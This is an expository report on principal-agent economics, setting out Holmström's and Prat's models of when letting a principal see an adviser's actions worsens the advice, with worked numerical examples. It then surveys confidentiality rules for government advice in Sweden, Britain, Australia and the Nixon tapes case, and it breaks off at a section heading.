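# Does observing an adviser's actions improve or worsen its advice?

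## Advisers, reputations and the kinds of disclosure

A doctor who chooses a treatment knows things that the patient does not, and the patient lives with the result. Economists call the doctor the agent and the patient the principal. The agent (or adviser, or expert) has private information and recommends or decides for the principal, the person or body that receives the advice and bears its results. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the doctor as an example of an agent, along with a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive serving a board.

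Much of the research on such pairs concerns transparency, meaning how much of the agent's conduct the principal can see. In his work on a "transparency paradox" in organisations, Bernstein described the belief that open organisations perform better as dominant in theory and practice, but found surprisingly little field research to support it.

Whether the belief holds for advice depends on what the principal sees. Suppose the doctor must choose between an operation and a course of tablets. The hospital could show the patient the recommendation to operate, or the result, meaning whether the operation turned out to be the right choice. It could release the discussion behind the recommendation, such as a recording of the meeting where three colleagues argued over the scan. It could publish the doctor's interests, such as consulting fees from the firm that makes the surgical equipment. Or it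 could pass on his reasons in a letter explaining why an operation is better than tablets in her case.

Economists use "action" for whatever the agent recommends, votes for or does. The consequence is whether that action turned out right or wrong for the principal. The principal sees the action under action transparency and the consequence under consequence transparency. She can have either without the other. For example, a patient who knows only a surgeon's success rate sees consequences but not the actions behind them, and a patient who moves abroad after hearing a recommendation does not find out whether it was right.

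A record of a discussion and a statement of reasons can look alike, but people produce them for different readers. Colleagues at a case meeting talk to each other and try out ideas they may soon drop. The doctor writes the patient a letter after deciding, and may leave out what really settled the decision. If the colleagues know their discussion will be published, it can become more like the letter. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes up Onora O'Neill's warning, from her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who know the public will read everything they write may shade the truth, and that employers may write references too bland to be informative.

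An agent's interests exist before he looks at any scan. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) separates them from his actions. In its model of an expert panel, the public sees every expert's report under every rule, and only the rule about publishing conflicts of interest varies. A published conflict helps an outsider interpret the recommendation, but it also lets her excuse the expert, because a report that favours the sponsor is what she would expect given his known bias.

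### Signals, types and equilibria

The true state is whether the patient needs the operation. The doctor cannot see it directly, but he has a private signal, his own reading of the scan, which is sometimes wrong. His type is his ability to identify the true state, which determines how often he reads the scan correctly.

The patient does not know the doctor's type, and in most of these models neither does the doctor. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes the doctor's ignorance as a typical assumption in the literature. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), a study of the committee that sets interest rates in the United States, reviews models with and without this assumption. Experts who are unsure of their ability tend to herd with others, while experts who know their ability may take unexpected positions to look clever.

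What the patient can learn from a recommendation depends on how she expects the doctor to choose it. In an equilibrium, the doctor does the best he can for himself given what the patient will conclude, and her conclusions fit what he actually does. In a separating equilibrium, he recommends the operation when the scan points to it and tablets when it does not, so his action reveals his signal. In a pooling equilibrium, he recommends the same thing, say tablets, whatever the scan shows, so the patient learns nothing about the scan from the recommendation. She also learns nothing about his skill, even after she finds out whether tablets were right, because an able doctor and a poor one would both have prescribed them.

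### The case for observing everything

The best-known argument for full transparency comes from Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model, the agent chooses a level of effort *a* that the principal cannot see. Effort and luck produce a payoff *x*, which both of them see, and the contract pays the agent a share *s*(*x*). A fixed salary gives the agent no reason to work hard, but pay that depends on *x* exposes him to risk, which he dislikes. Holmström asked when a further observation *y*, such as one from a supervisor's visit, would allow a better contract *s*(*x*, *y*).

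His answer turns on whether *y* carries information about effort beyond what *x* already carries. Write *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) for the joint probability density of the two observations when the agent's effort is *a*. Suppose it factors as

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*).

Effort then enters only through *x*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about *a* from *y*. Holmström called *y* informative when no such factoring exists. He proved that a contract using *y* can make both principal and agent strictly better off if and only if *y* is informative.

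Even a very noisy observation of the agent can be useful, because the principal can give it a small weight, which improves the incentive while adding too little risk to matter much to either side. Holmström concluded that even casual supervision can benefit both parties. He gave the example of a repairman whose machine breaks down. If the owner can find out which part failed, she will pay him more when the fault was outside his control, and she gets the same effort from him at lower cost. His later Nobel lecture describes a case where the extra observation is worthless. If a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss, the size of the loss gives no evidence of carelessness beyond the burglary itself, so the insurer should charge a deductible and cover the rest.

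In this setting, more information can never hurt the principal, because she writes the pay formula and can leave *y* out of it. The result assumes that *y* costs nothing to collect and that the contract can use it freely. Holmström also had to assume that the agent has a single best response to the optimal contract, and he left open how widely that holds. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists nevertheless consider the principle the most robust result in the study of hidden effort, and researchers have judged chief executives' pay by whether contracts leave out informative signals.

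### When the reward is a good opinion

Patients usually pay a doctor the same fee whether or not the treatment works. The doctor still gains or loses by what the patient thinks of him afterwards, which affects whether she comes back, what she tells her friends and whether a better hospital offers him a job. An adviser has career concerns when he wants others to think him able because his future work or standing depends on it. Holmström remarks in his lecture that such motives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary. They can also be too strong, and lead people to pander to their superiors. They fade as a career nears its end, and *Why do experts give simple advice?* infers from this that a client may prefer an older expert of lower expected competence to a younger and probably abler one, because the older expert has less future business to protect.

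*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) models an agent whose pay does not depend on anything the principal sees and who cares only about how likely she thinks it is that he is able. The safeguard in Holmström's 1979 argument is that the principal can leave an observation out of the pay formula. It fails here because she cannot stop the observation from affecting her opinion of the agent. For example, a patient who sees a doctor recommend tablets will draw some conclusion from it. The doctor knows this, and in Prat's model that can lead him to ignore a useful signal and recommend what people expect of an able doctor. Prat's survey chapter, *The More Closely We Are Watched, the Better We Behave?*, accordingly ties Holmström's result to complete contracts.

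An observed outcome can also raise or lower an adviser's reputation, but on average it leaves it unchanged. Suppose a patient thinks her doctor is equally likely to be able or poor, and that operations succeed nine times in ten under an able doctor and five times in ten under a poor one. After a success, her belief that he is able rises from 50 to 64 per cent. After a failure, it falls to 17 per cent. She expects success seven times in ten, so her belief afterwards averages 50 per cent. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, used this property to study managers who propose investments. A manager who is indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer one project to another, so he may as well propose the best one for the firm. A manager who dislikes risk would rather propose nothing, however much a project would earn the firm, because any project adds uncertainty to his reputation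 without raising it on average.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, carry the thought over to advice, and a conservative treatment against an innovative procedure is one of their illustrations. They assume that the safe option produces no visible success or failure, so that recommending it leaves the expert's reputation where it was. Let *G* be what the expert gains from the boost to his reputation after a visible success, and *L* what he loses after a visible failure. He recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

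*L* / (*G* + *L*).

If he loses three times as much from a failure as he gains from a success, he will suggest the innovative procedure only when it has at least a 75 per cent chance of success, even if the patient would accept 50 per cent. A bonus for success increases *G* and so reduces the chance of success he requires.

So seeing results can distort advice too, at least when only one of the options produces a visible result. The doctor in this model is cautious because he fears a visible failure, and the patient infers nothing from a recommendation of tablets itself. In Prat's model, the doctor feels pressure to conform because the patient does infer something from the recommendation.

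### Effort, conformity and sorting

Observation can have two opposing effects on an adviser. The effort effect is the extra preparation an agent does because someone is watching, as in Holmström's 1999 effort model, where agents work harder when their output is easier to observe. A doctor who expects a colleague to review the file, for example, reads the scan twice. The conformity effect occurs when an agent sets aside his own signal and does what people expect an able agent to do. Both can occur in the same doctor, who reads the scan twice and then prescribes the usual tablets despite his own reading of it.

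Decision quality is how often the agent's action fits the true state, and it is what the patient cares about today. Sorting is how much she learns about the doctor's ability, which matters if she will need a doctor again and can choose between this one and another. One can improve while the other worsens. Prat cites earlier models in which more information makes the agent work less hard but helps the principal tell good agents from bad. Complete conformity worsens both, because a doctor who prescribes tablets to everyone treats some patients wrongly and gives none of them any evidence of his skill.

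Prat's 2005 paper uses "discipline" to mean decision quality, the fit between the agent's action and the principal's interest, while Hansen and colleagues, including Prat, use it to mean effort. A claim that transparency "improves discipline" could therefore mean that the advice got better, or only that the advisers worked harder on it. Below, "decision quality" and "effort effect" refer to these two meanings, and "discipline" appears only where an author's use of it needs explaining.

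### Secrecy towards outsiders

Prat distinguishes a "third-party rationale" for secrecy from an "agency rationale". Under the third-party rationale, which explains much secrecy, the principal would like to see everything herself and gives up information only because others would see it too. Voters may accept ignorance of military matters because hostile countries would also learn about them. Shareholders may want their company to keep an unpatentable process quiet because competitors would learn about it. The agency rationale is the stronger and odder claim that the principal does better without the information even if nobody else gets it, because the agent behaves differently when he knows that she will have it.

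We can tell these objections to disclosure apart by asking whether they would remain if it were settled, before the agent acted, that only the principal could read the record, with no risk of a leak. An objection that would disappear concerns third parties. One that would remain, and that neither privacy nor the cost of disclosure explains, concerns how observation affects the agent, which is the subject of the rest of this report.

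Actual disclosure rules often serve both purposes. An investment fund that publishes its holdings weeks late stops rivals from copying its trades, and it also stops investors from judging each purchase immediately. Evidence that rivals exploit early disclosure is a good reason for the delay, but it doesn't show whether the manager would choose worse investments if his investors were watching.

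## Prat's model of an expert whose action is observed

Prat published *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* in the *American Economic Review* in 2005, after circulating several versions from 2002. In every version, a principal already sees how her agent's choice turned out, and Prat asks whether she should also see the choice itself. His answer depends on where ability matters most, and he gives an exact condition.

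### The model

Suppose the principal is the director of a clinic and the agent is a doctor. The director decides whether to keep him. A patient needs an operation (the state *x* is 1) with probability *p*, and otherwise needs only tablets (*x* = 0). The doctor operates (*a* = 1) or prescribes tablets (*a* = 0). The consequence *u* is 1 if the treatment fits the patient and 0 if it does not. The doctor's type is *g* (good) or *b* (bad). He and the director both believe he is good with probability γ, and neither knows anything more about his type.

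Before choosing, the doctor reads a scan. His signal *y* is 1 if the scan looks to him like a case for surgery and 0 if it does not. Write *q*(*x*, type) for the probability that a doctor of that type sees a 1 when the state is *x*. Prat assumes

0 < *q*(0, *g*) < *q*(0, *b*) < *q*(1, *b*) < *q*(1, *g*) < 1.

Doctors of both types see a 1 more often when the patient needs surgery, and good doctors make fewer mistakes in both directions. Prat also assumes that whichever signal the doctor sees is more likely to be right than wrong, so the scan is worth acting on. This would fail if, for example, almost no patients needed surgery. Even a good doctor would then do best to ignore a weak sign of trouble and prescribe tablets.

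The doctor's payoff is the director's final belief that he is good. He doesn't benefit from the patient's recovery or mind working hard. The director cares about *u*, and she also wants to learn the doctor's type because she can replace him.

Prat compares hiding the action with revealing it. If it is hidden, the director learns only *u*, perhaps from an audit that marks each case right or wrong without naming the treatment. If it is revealed, she also learns *a* and can then work out *x*. Even when the action is hidden, a director who learns from a laboratory that the patient needed surgery can combine this with the audit and infer the treatment. Hiding the action therefore requires hiding the state too. In his 2004 version, Prat makes this point about an investor who can work out what her fund bought because she knows its return and the prices of the only two assets it could hold. She could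 not do this if there were hundreds of assets.

The model's central idea is the smart signal. Imagine that the director could look over the doctor's shoulder and see his signal *y* directly. Prat calls a signal smart if seeing it would raise her opinion of the doctor. The signal *y* = 1 is smart if

*p* · [*q*(1, *g*) − *q*(1, *b*)] > (1 − *p*) · [*q*(0, *b*) − *q*(0, *g*)].

The left side measures how many more needed operations a good doctor spots than a bad one. The right side measures how many more false alarms he avoids. If the left side is larger, good doctors see *y* = 1 more often than bad doctors do, so *y* = 1 is the smart signal, the one that suggests the doctor is good. If the right side is larger, the smart signal is *y* = 0.

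### The example

Prat's example sets γ and *p* at 1/2, *q*(1, *g*) at 1, and the other three probabilities at 1/2. When the patient needs surgery, a good doctor always sees it. When the patient needs only tablets, his reading is a coin toss, and a bad doctor's reading is always a coin toss. In the 2002 version, Prat interprets *x* = 1 as a structural change that only good agents notice and *x* = 0 as business as usual, when ability gives no advantage. (The numbers break some of the strict inequalities above, but a slight adjustment restores them without changing the conclusion.)

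Good doctors see a 1 in three-quarters of patients and bad doctors in half. If the director could see the signal, she would believe the doctor good with probability 3/5 after a 1 and 1/3 after a 0, so *y* = 1 is smart. Although a 0 is worse news about the doctor, it is the more reliable signal about the patient. It is right two times in three, while a 1 is right three times in five.

Suppose the director sees the treatment and expects the doctor to follow his signal. Her belief that he is good will then be:

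| | Patient needed surgery | Patient needed tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor operated | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Doctor prescribed tablets | 0 | 1/2 |

The zero arises because a good doctor never misses a patient who needs surgery. When the patient needed only tablets, she learns nothing about the doctor's type from the treatment, because doctors of both types were equally likely to choose either treatment.

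Now take a doctor who sees a 0. He thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the patient needs surgery. If he prescribes tablets, his expected reputation is

(1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3.

If he operates, it is

(1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.

So he operates, although he thinks the operation is twice as likely to be wrong as right. The director expected a doctor with this signal to prescribe tablets, so her expectations don't match his behaviour and the separating equilibrium fails.

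Prat proves that there is also no equilibrium in which only some of the doctors who see a 0 operate. The more of them operate, the less the director learns about ability from an operation, whether it proves right or wrong. In the example, a doctor who sees a 0 expects a reputation of 5/9 from operating if all the others follow their signals, and close to 1/2 if nearly all the others operate. Tablets give him 1/3 in both cases, so he prefers to operate. That leaves only pooling equilibria, such as operating on everyone or prescribing tablets to everyone. The doctor is then right half the time, and the director learns nothing about him.

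When the action is hidden, the doctor can follow his signal. He then correctly treats three-quarters of the patients who need surgery and half of the others, so his success rate is 5/8. Good doctors succeed three times in four and bad ones half the time, so the director's belief that the doctor is good is 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Prat's March 2005 manuscript gives 2/5 for the belief after a failure, but this cannot be right because her beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2. Using 1/3 gives (5/8 × 3/5) + (3/8 × 1/3) = 1/2, while 2/5 would give 0.525. The error does not affect the argument, which needs only that the director think better of the doctor after a success than after a failure.

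A doctor who sees a 0 now expects a reputation of about 0.51 from tablets and 0.42 from an operation, so he prescribes tablets. He has private reason to think he is probably bad, but he doesn't have to operate to hide this because the director cannot tell which signal he saw.

Revealing the treatment thus lowers the success rate by one patient in eight, from 5/8 to 1/2, and leaves the director unable to tell good doctors from bad. Doctors gain nothing from this on average, because their expected reputation is 1/2 whether or not the treatment is revealed. Each still conforms because he would look worse if he alone were honest.

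Conforming can mean taking the less cautious action. Here doctors are tempted to operate because good doctors are best at spotting a hidden need for surgery. If good doctors stood out by recognising patients who could safely avoid surgery, doctors would be tempted to prescribe tablets.

### Yes men

Canice Prendergast described a related distortion in his 1993 article on "yes men". In his model, as Prat summarises it, a worker spends effort to find out something his boss wants to know. The boss has some information of her own, and the worker has a rough idea of what it is. If she pays him according to his report, he shades it towards what he thinks she already believes, and some of his information is lost. She may do better to pay him the same whatever he reports, which makes him completely honest but gives him no reason to put in more than the minimum effort.

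Prendergast's worker distorts his report for money, because the boss checks it against her own information. Prat's doctor chooses the treatment that would make him look able. He has no pay at stake, and the director has no private opinion about the patient for him to echo. Prat describes the two papers as complementary, since Prendergast's compares ways of paying an agent and his own compares cases that differ in what the principal can see.

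Prat also cites a 1999 working paper by Christopher Avery and Margaret Meyer on advisers who may be biased. They found that keeping a record of an adviser's past recommendations can make his advice worse without helping the principal to judge him. But the principal in their model never sees how the advice turned out, so the model cannot separate the effect of seeing actions from the effect of seeing results.

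### When seeing the action does no harm

Prat shows in Proposition 1 that when the action is hidden, there is always an equilibrium in which the agent follows his signal. This is because success raises his reputation, and following the signal gives him the best chance of success.

Proposition 2 covers the revealed action. Let *Q*(0) and *Q*(1) be the overall probabilities that a doctor sees a 1 in each state, averaged over good and bad doctors:

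*Q*(*x*) = γ · *q*(*x*, *g*) + (1 − γ) · *q*(*x*, *b*).

Let *R* be the advantage of ability in state 0 divided by its advantage in state 1:

*R* = [*q*(0, *b*) − *q*(0, *g*)] / [*q*(1, *g*) − *q*(1, *b*)].

An equilibrium in which the agent follows his signal exists if and only if

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [*Q*(0) / *Q*(1)] ≤ *R* ≤ [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [(1 − *Q*(0)) / (1 − *Q*(1))].

This is condition (4) in the 2005 paper. When it fails, no equilibrium conveys any of the agent's information, even partially.

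Suppose that *y* = 1 is the smart signal, so that a doctor who sees a 0 is tempted to operate. If the patient turns out to need surgery, he gains reputation, and if not, he loses it. Prat's proof shows that, once each possibility is weighted by its likelihood, honesty is best when

*p* · [*q*(1, *g*) − *q*(1, *b*)] / *Q*(1) ≤ (1 − *p*) · [*q*(0, *b*) − *q*(0, *g*)] / *Q*(0).

The left side is proportional to the expected gain from a lucky operation and the right side to the expected loss from an unlucky one. Rearranging gives the first inequality in condition (4). A wrong operation must therefore be embarrassing enough to deter the doctor, and it is embarrassing only if good doctors are better than bad ones at recognising patients who do not need surgery. In the example they are no better, so *R* is zero and nothing deters the doctor from operating.

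The second inequality covers the opposite case, where *y* = 0 is smart and a doctor who sees a 1 is tempted to prescribe tablets. Only one of the two inequalities can fail at a time. The two cases meet at *R* = *p*/(1 − *p*), where neither signal is smart. This value always lies between the two limits, so a signal can be somewhat smart without doing harm.

By Proposition 3, the principal should reveal the action if condition (4) holds, because doing so improves sorting and leaves decision quality unchanged. If condition (4) fails, revealing the action worsens both.

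Prat varies the example by lowering *q*(0, *g*), good doctors' rate of false alarms, below 1/2, so that they do better than a coin toss when the patient needs only tablets. Then *R* equals 1 − 2*q*(0, *g*) and the lower limit is (1 + 2*q*(0, *g*))/3, so the two are equal at *q*(0, *g*) = 1/4. The success rate when doctors follow their signals is 0.75 − *q*(0, *g*)/4.

| False alarms by good doctors, *q*(0, *g*) | *R* | Lower limit | Success, action hidden | Success, action revealed |
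|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At 0.2, the director loses nothing by seeing the treatment. At 0.3, seeing it reduces the success rate from 0.675 to 0.50, although the doctors are only slightly less skilled. The drop is abrupt because in this model the whole equilibrium disappears once a doctor with the less flattering signal no longer does better by being honest. In practice, advisers differ in how much they care about reputation, so the decline would probably be more gradual.

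### A promise the principal wants to break

Suppose the director promises not to look at the treatment, and the doctor believes her and follows his signal. He then gets a case wrong. In the original example, she now thinks he is good with probability 1/3, but she could learn more from the patient's file. If he prescribed tablets, he is certainly bad, and if he operated, the chance that he is good is still 1/2. Since the doctor has already acted, looking can no longer distort his choice and can only help her decide whether to keep him.

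To calculate how much she gains from reading the file, we can borrow an assumption from the 2002 version of Prat's paper, in which the principal compares the agent with a rival whose chance of being good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and keeps whichever looks better. In the original example, reading the file raises the chance that her next doctor is good from 63.3 to 64.6 per cent. When *q*(0, *g*) is 0.2, reading it raises that chance only from 64.9 to 65.2 per cent. Her gain from looking, and so her temptation to look, is about four times as large in the original example, where the doctor's honesty depends on her not looking, as in the second case, where looking would do no harm.

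Prat proves this more generally. He holds fixed how often good doctors are right overall and how often doctors as a group see each signal in each state. He then shifts the advantage of ability towards the state that the smart signal indicates. The treatment becomes more revealing about the doctor, which increases the principal's gain from looking afterwards. It also makes the doctor keener to fake the smart signal, which increases the value of a promise not to look. (The proposition as printed in 2002 gets the direction of *R* wrong, but its proof establishes this result.)

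A doctor who foresees this will not trust the director's mere promise not to read the file. If he expects her to read it, he acts as he would if the treatment were revealed, and she loses the benefit of secrecy even if she never reads the file. An audit that never records the treatment would convince him more than a rule against opening the file.

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model where a principal screens an agent who exerts effort and sends signals. If the principal chooses the precision of her screening privately, and precision costs her nothing, she inevitably chooses more than is good for her, because the agent anticipates her choice. She can avoid this by publicly committing, before the agent exerts effort, to either a level of precision or a standard for approval.

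### Agents who know their ability

The model assumes that the doctor knows no more about his ability than the director does. This assumption is important because a doctor who knew he was good would trust his scan more and have more reason to follow it. In the 2002 version, Prat tests the assumption by giving the agent in the original example a hint about his own type. The hint is correct with probability *k*.

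If *k* = 1, the agent knows his type, and an informative equilibrium exists even when the action is revealed. Good doctors follow their scans, while bad doctors ignore theirs and operate about 93 per cent of the time. The success rate is 5/8, the same as when the action is hidden, so revealing the action no longer harms decision quality. This is partly because a bad doctor's scan in this example is pure noise, and he loses nothing by ignoring it. If bad doctors also had useful evidence, their conformity would still lower the success rate.

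If *k* is below √7 − 2, or about 0.65, no informative equilibrium exists, just as when the doctor has no hint. Prat concluded that his result holds with some self-knowledge "but not … a lot of it". He was more favourable in his 2005 paper, where he reported from a 2003 version that self-knowledge weakens the incentive to conform but the main results still hold. How far the model applies therefore depends on how well experts can judge themselves. In 2002 Prat considered that question mostly open, and cited evidence that people know something about their own skill but tend to overestimate it.

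### The shape of the reward

Prat's agent values equal-sized increases in reputation equally, so a rise from 20 to 30 per cent is worth as much to him as one from 80 to 90. Prat gives two settings where this would be true. In the contest with a rival just described, the agent's chance of keeping his job equals the principal's belief that he is good. In the second setting, employers bid for the agent, and his wage increases in proportion to that belief.

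The assumption matters little when the action is hidden, because the director can then end up with only two beliefs about the doctor, a higher one after a success and a lower one after a failure. Any doctor who prefers the higher one will try to succeed. Prat also reports that if the agent's reward never falls as his reputation rises, hiding the action more often cannot eliminate an equilibrium in which he makes the best use of his signal.

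That argument assumes that every choice leads to a visible success or failure that reflects on the agent's ability, and it can fail if one option does not. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can say "take the action", or he can add a condition, such as taking a treatment only if certain symptoms appear. The condition makes the advice more accurate only if he is competent, so the outcome is evidence of his ability. Simple advice is right half the time whether or not he is competent, so its outcome is not. An expert whose reward is linear in reputation adds the condition, but one who would lose more from a fall in reputation than he would gain from an equal rise may leave it out. For example, suppose his reputation is worth *w* times the square root of the probability the client assigns to his being competent, he has a one-in-four chance of being competent, and the condition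 is highly informative. He then adds the condition only if *w* is below about 3.07, where the client making the right choice is worth 1 to him.

In the model by Lukyanov and Vlasova described earlier, an expert can also avoid being tested by recommending the safe option, and he recommends a risk only above a certain chance of success. If failures become more damaging as an expert's standing rises, and the rewards for success don't grow fast enough to compensate, experts of high standing demand stronger evidence before they recommend a risk. They should then recommend risks less often than juniors and succeed more often when they do. Lukyanov and Vlasova also give a counterexample in which successes reveal especially much about experts of high standing, and the pattern reverses. They suggest ways to test the prediction but do not test it themselves.

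Clearer results can also deter experts from giving advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert who can issue a favourable certificate to a series of clients, whose effort also affects the outcome. If effort becomes easier, clients try harder, so a failure is stronger evidence about the expert and weaker evidence about the clients. In some cases the expert then withholds advice permanently, which leaves the clients worse off.

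### Paying the adviser

Prat rules out long-term contracts that depend on performance. He regards this as the crucial restriction, because Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed in 1992 that career concerns stay strong even when pay depends on results. But a large enough bonus for success would solve the problem in his example. A doctor who sees a 0 gains 2/9 in expected reputation by operating instead of prescribing tablets, but his chance of success falls by 1/3. A bonus worth at least 2/3 would therefore remove his incentive to operate, where 1 is the value to him of the director going from certain he is bad to certain he is good. The director could then see the treatment and still get the doctor's real opinion. The bonus would have to be large if reputation is worth many years of future income.

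Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, consider another adviser who recommends too few risky projects because he fears a visible failure. They prove that the cheapest contract to correct this pays him only when a recommended project fails, so a bonus for success may cost more than necessary.

Suppose the organisation wants him to recommend any project with at least a 60 per cent chance of success, and the projects above that line average 80 per cent. To make recommending a borderline project worth one more unit to him, it can pay about 1.67 after a success or 2.5 after a failure. The success bonus costs 1.33 per recommendation on average, because it mostly rewards strong projects that he would have recommended anyway. The failure payment costs only 0.5 on average, because strong projects rarely fail. It could be a guarantee that he keeps his job.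 Even so, the organisation never removes all of his excess caution, because the last bit of correction would cost more than it brings in.

In Lukyanov and colleagues' model, good and bad advisers are equally likely to see any given level of evidence, so no signal is smart. Advisers therefore feel no pressure to imitate a good adviser's choice and fear only a visible failure. Secrecy can still help, for example when a reviewer vetoes some bad projects before launch. If outsiders see the veto, it damages the adviser as much as a failed launch would. If they cannot tell the veto from safe advice, he has less to fear from recommending a risk, and the organisation can pay him less to do so. Lukyanov and colleagues limit this conclusion to advisers who are still too cautious, since a strong enough review could make advisers too bold.

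### Which equilibrium to expect

Prat compares the best equilibrium for the principal under each arrangement, but worse ones also exist, so hiding the action makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the doctor might operate on everyone even when the action is hidden. The director would then learn nothing from his results, and the doctor would have no reputational reason to change.

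Still, there is good reason to expect honesty when the action is hidden. If the doctor cared even slightly about his patients, he would follow the scan instead of operating on everyone, since this would help them without hurting his reputation. When the action is revealed, such slight concern may not be enough, because the director might think badly of a doctor who departs from the usual treatment.

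When condition (4) fails, Prat also assumes that the agent settles on the action that is more often right. If doctors settled on the other treatment because it looked smarter, the director would lose more than Prat's comparison suggests.

Lukyanov and Salakhov face the same difficulty in their model of expert panels, which always has an equilibrium in which experts ignore their evidence. They give each expert a small probability of being forced to report her evidence and let that probability shrink to zero. Under some disclosure rules the experts return to ignoring their evidence, but under another they do not. This lets Lukyanov and Salakhov compare the rules without choosing an equilibrium that favours one of them.

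### More states, unequal errors and effort

With more than two states, the pressure to conform can be even stronger. In the 2002 version, Prat gives an example with three equally likely states and a matching action for each. If the agent follows his signal, the principal's belief that he is good is 1/2 when he takes action 1 and is right. When he takes action 2, it is 4/5 if he is right and 3/5 if he is wrong. An agent whose signal points to action 1 would therefore rather be wrong with action 2 than right with action 1, so the risk of being wrong cannot keep him honest. For models with more than two states, Prat shows only when full honesty is impossible. He does not rule out equilibria that convey part of the agent's information, so the example does not establish that the principal should hide the action.

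Prat also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a scan leaves a 30 per cent chance that a patient needs surgery, and that missing this would be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. A doctor who wants to be right prescribes tablets, but the patient would be better off with the operation. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show that observing consequences can make the principal worse off when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, because it pushes the expert towards whichever action is more likely to be right. They also find that the principal should never observe both the action and its consequence when one state is initially much more likely than the other. The first finding qualifies Prat's support for observing consequences, and the second strengthens, in the cases it covers, his warning against observing the action as well.

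Finally, Prat's agent only has to choose, whereas a surgeon also has to perform the operation and may do so more carefully if someone is watching. *Motivating Careerists* (2020) models an official who decides whether to begin a reform and then how much effort to put into it. As in Prat's model, observing more than the outcome can lead the official to make a conformist decision about the reform. But once the reform is under way, in some cases he works harder under full transparency. A principal may then have to accept worse choices in return for better execution, and which matters more depends on how much each contributes to the result.

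## Keeping advice confidential until its results are known

Prat compares a principal who always sees the action with one who never does. Governments mostly do something in between, keeping an official's advice confidential while ministers decide and releasing some of the file later. When Prat wrote, more than thirty countries had open-government codes, and he cites a 2001 paper by Maurice Frankel reporting that all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress.

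Sweden has the oldest such law. As Prat describes it, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the authorities have implemented it, so working papers and internal recommendations become public only when voters can begin to judge the consequences. The wording of the law doesn't quite match this. *The Freedom of the Press Act* (1949) in the Swedish Code of Statutes lets anyone publish official documents. In an older version of the text on CYRILLA, a legal database, an internal memorandum that never left the authority is not official unless the authority files and registers it, except for any part that adds facts to the case. Some advice may therefore stay confidential permanently, even after the decision's results are known.

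Britain leaves more to judgment. Sections 35 and 36 of its Freedom of Information Act protect policy advice, but a judge can still order its release in the public interest, according to the BBC's *Is this the end for the Freedom of Information Act?*. The former minister Jack Straw wanted to exempt all such advice so that judges could not order its release.

In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to strengthen the country's protection for advice. Parliament's Bills Digest (2025) explained that the bill would have listed factors weighing against the release of deliberative material and widened the exemption for cabinet documents, and it noted overwhelming criticism. The change for deliberative material drew on reviews from 2015 and 2019 that examined how the existing law affects "frank and fearless advice", according to a Senate committee's chapter in the Parliament of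 Australia's *Key issues*. The government withdrew the bill in March 2026 because the Senate would not pass it, though the Senate record on OpenAustralia (2026) shows that the government remained committed to reform. The Parliament of Australia's page on the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) lists it as "Not Proceeding", so the old exemption remains.

### The argument from candour

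The best-known legal defence of confidential advice comes from *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor had demanded tapes of President Nixon's conversations with his aides for use in a criminal trial, and Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to withhold them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him but agreed that advisers who expect publicity may be less frank, out of "a concern for appearances" and a wish to protect themselves. It added that secrecy in government was not new. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 met in private, and its records stayed sealed for more than thirty years.

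Prat links this reasoning to his model, since an aide who worries about appearances has career concerns. He also cites George Mason, a delegate to the Convention, who defended its secrecy for a different reason. Mason thought the public might misjudge the parts of a plan before it could see the whole. That would be a reason to wait even if every delegate would have spoken just as frankly in public.

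The Court nevertheless ordered Nixon to give the tapes to the trial judge, who would inspect them privately and release only what the trial needed. It did not believe that "infrequent occasions of disclosure" in criminal cases would make advisers less candid. It quoted an earlier opinion about juries, in which Justice Cardozo argued that an honest juror will not be afraid to speak his mind merely because a court may occasionally examine what the jury said. The Court therefore accepted that regular publication would change advice, but denied that a small chance of publication would. The only evidence it offered for either claim was "human experience".

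The president hears his aides' advice whether or not the tapes are sealed. If he is the principal, sealing the tapes protects his aides from the opinions of voters and future employers, but an aide who wants to please him can still tell him what he hopes to hear. Prat's model applies more directly if the voters are the principal, because they bear the results of the decision and sealing the tapes keeps the advice from them.

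The argument is also stronger for opinions than for facts. A table of hospital waiting times shows little about what anyone advised, so officials have less reason to fear its release. Sweden's exception for factual material follows this distinction, but Nova Scotia is about to abandon it. Stevens (2026), in *N.S. privacy commissioner questions transparency around cabinet records*, reported that from April the Canadian province will shield all cabinet records from information requests. The province can already withhold whatever would reveal the substance of cabinet discussions, and it routinely releases only the background information. Protecting candour can hardly be the reason to withhold that background information too.

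### Does disclosure chill written advice?

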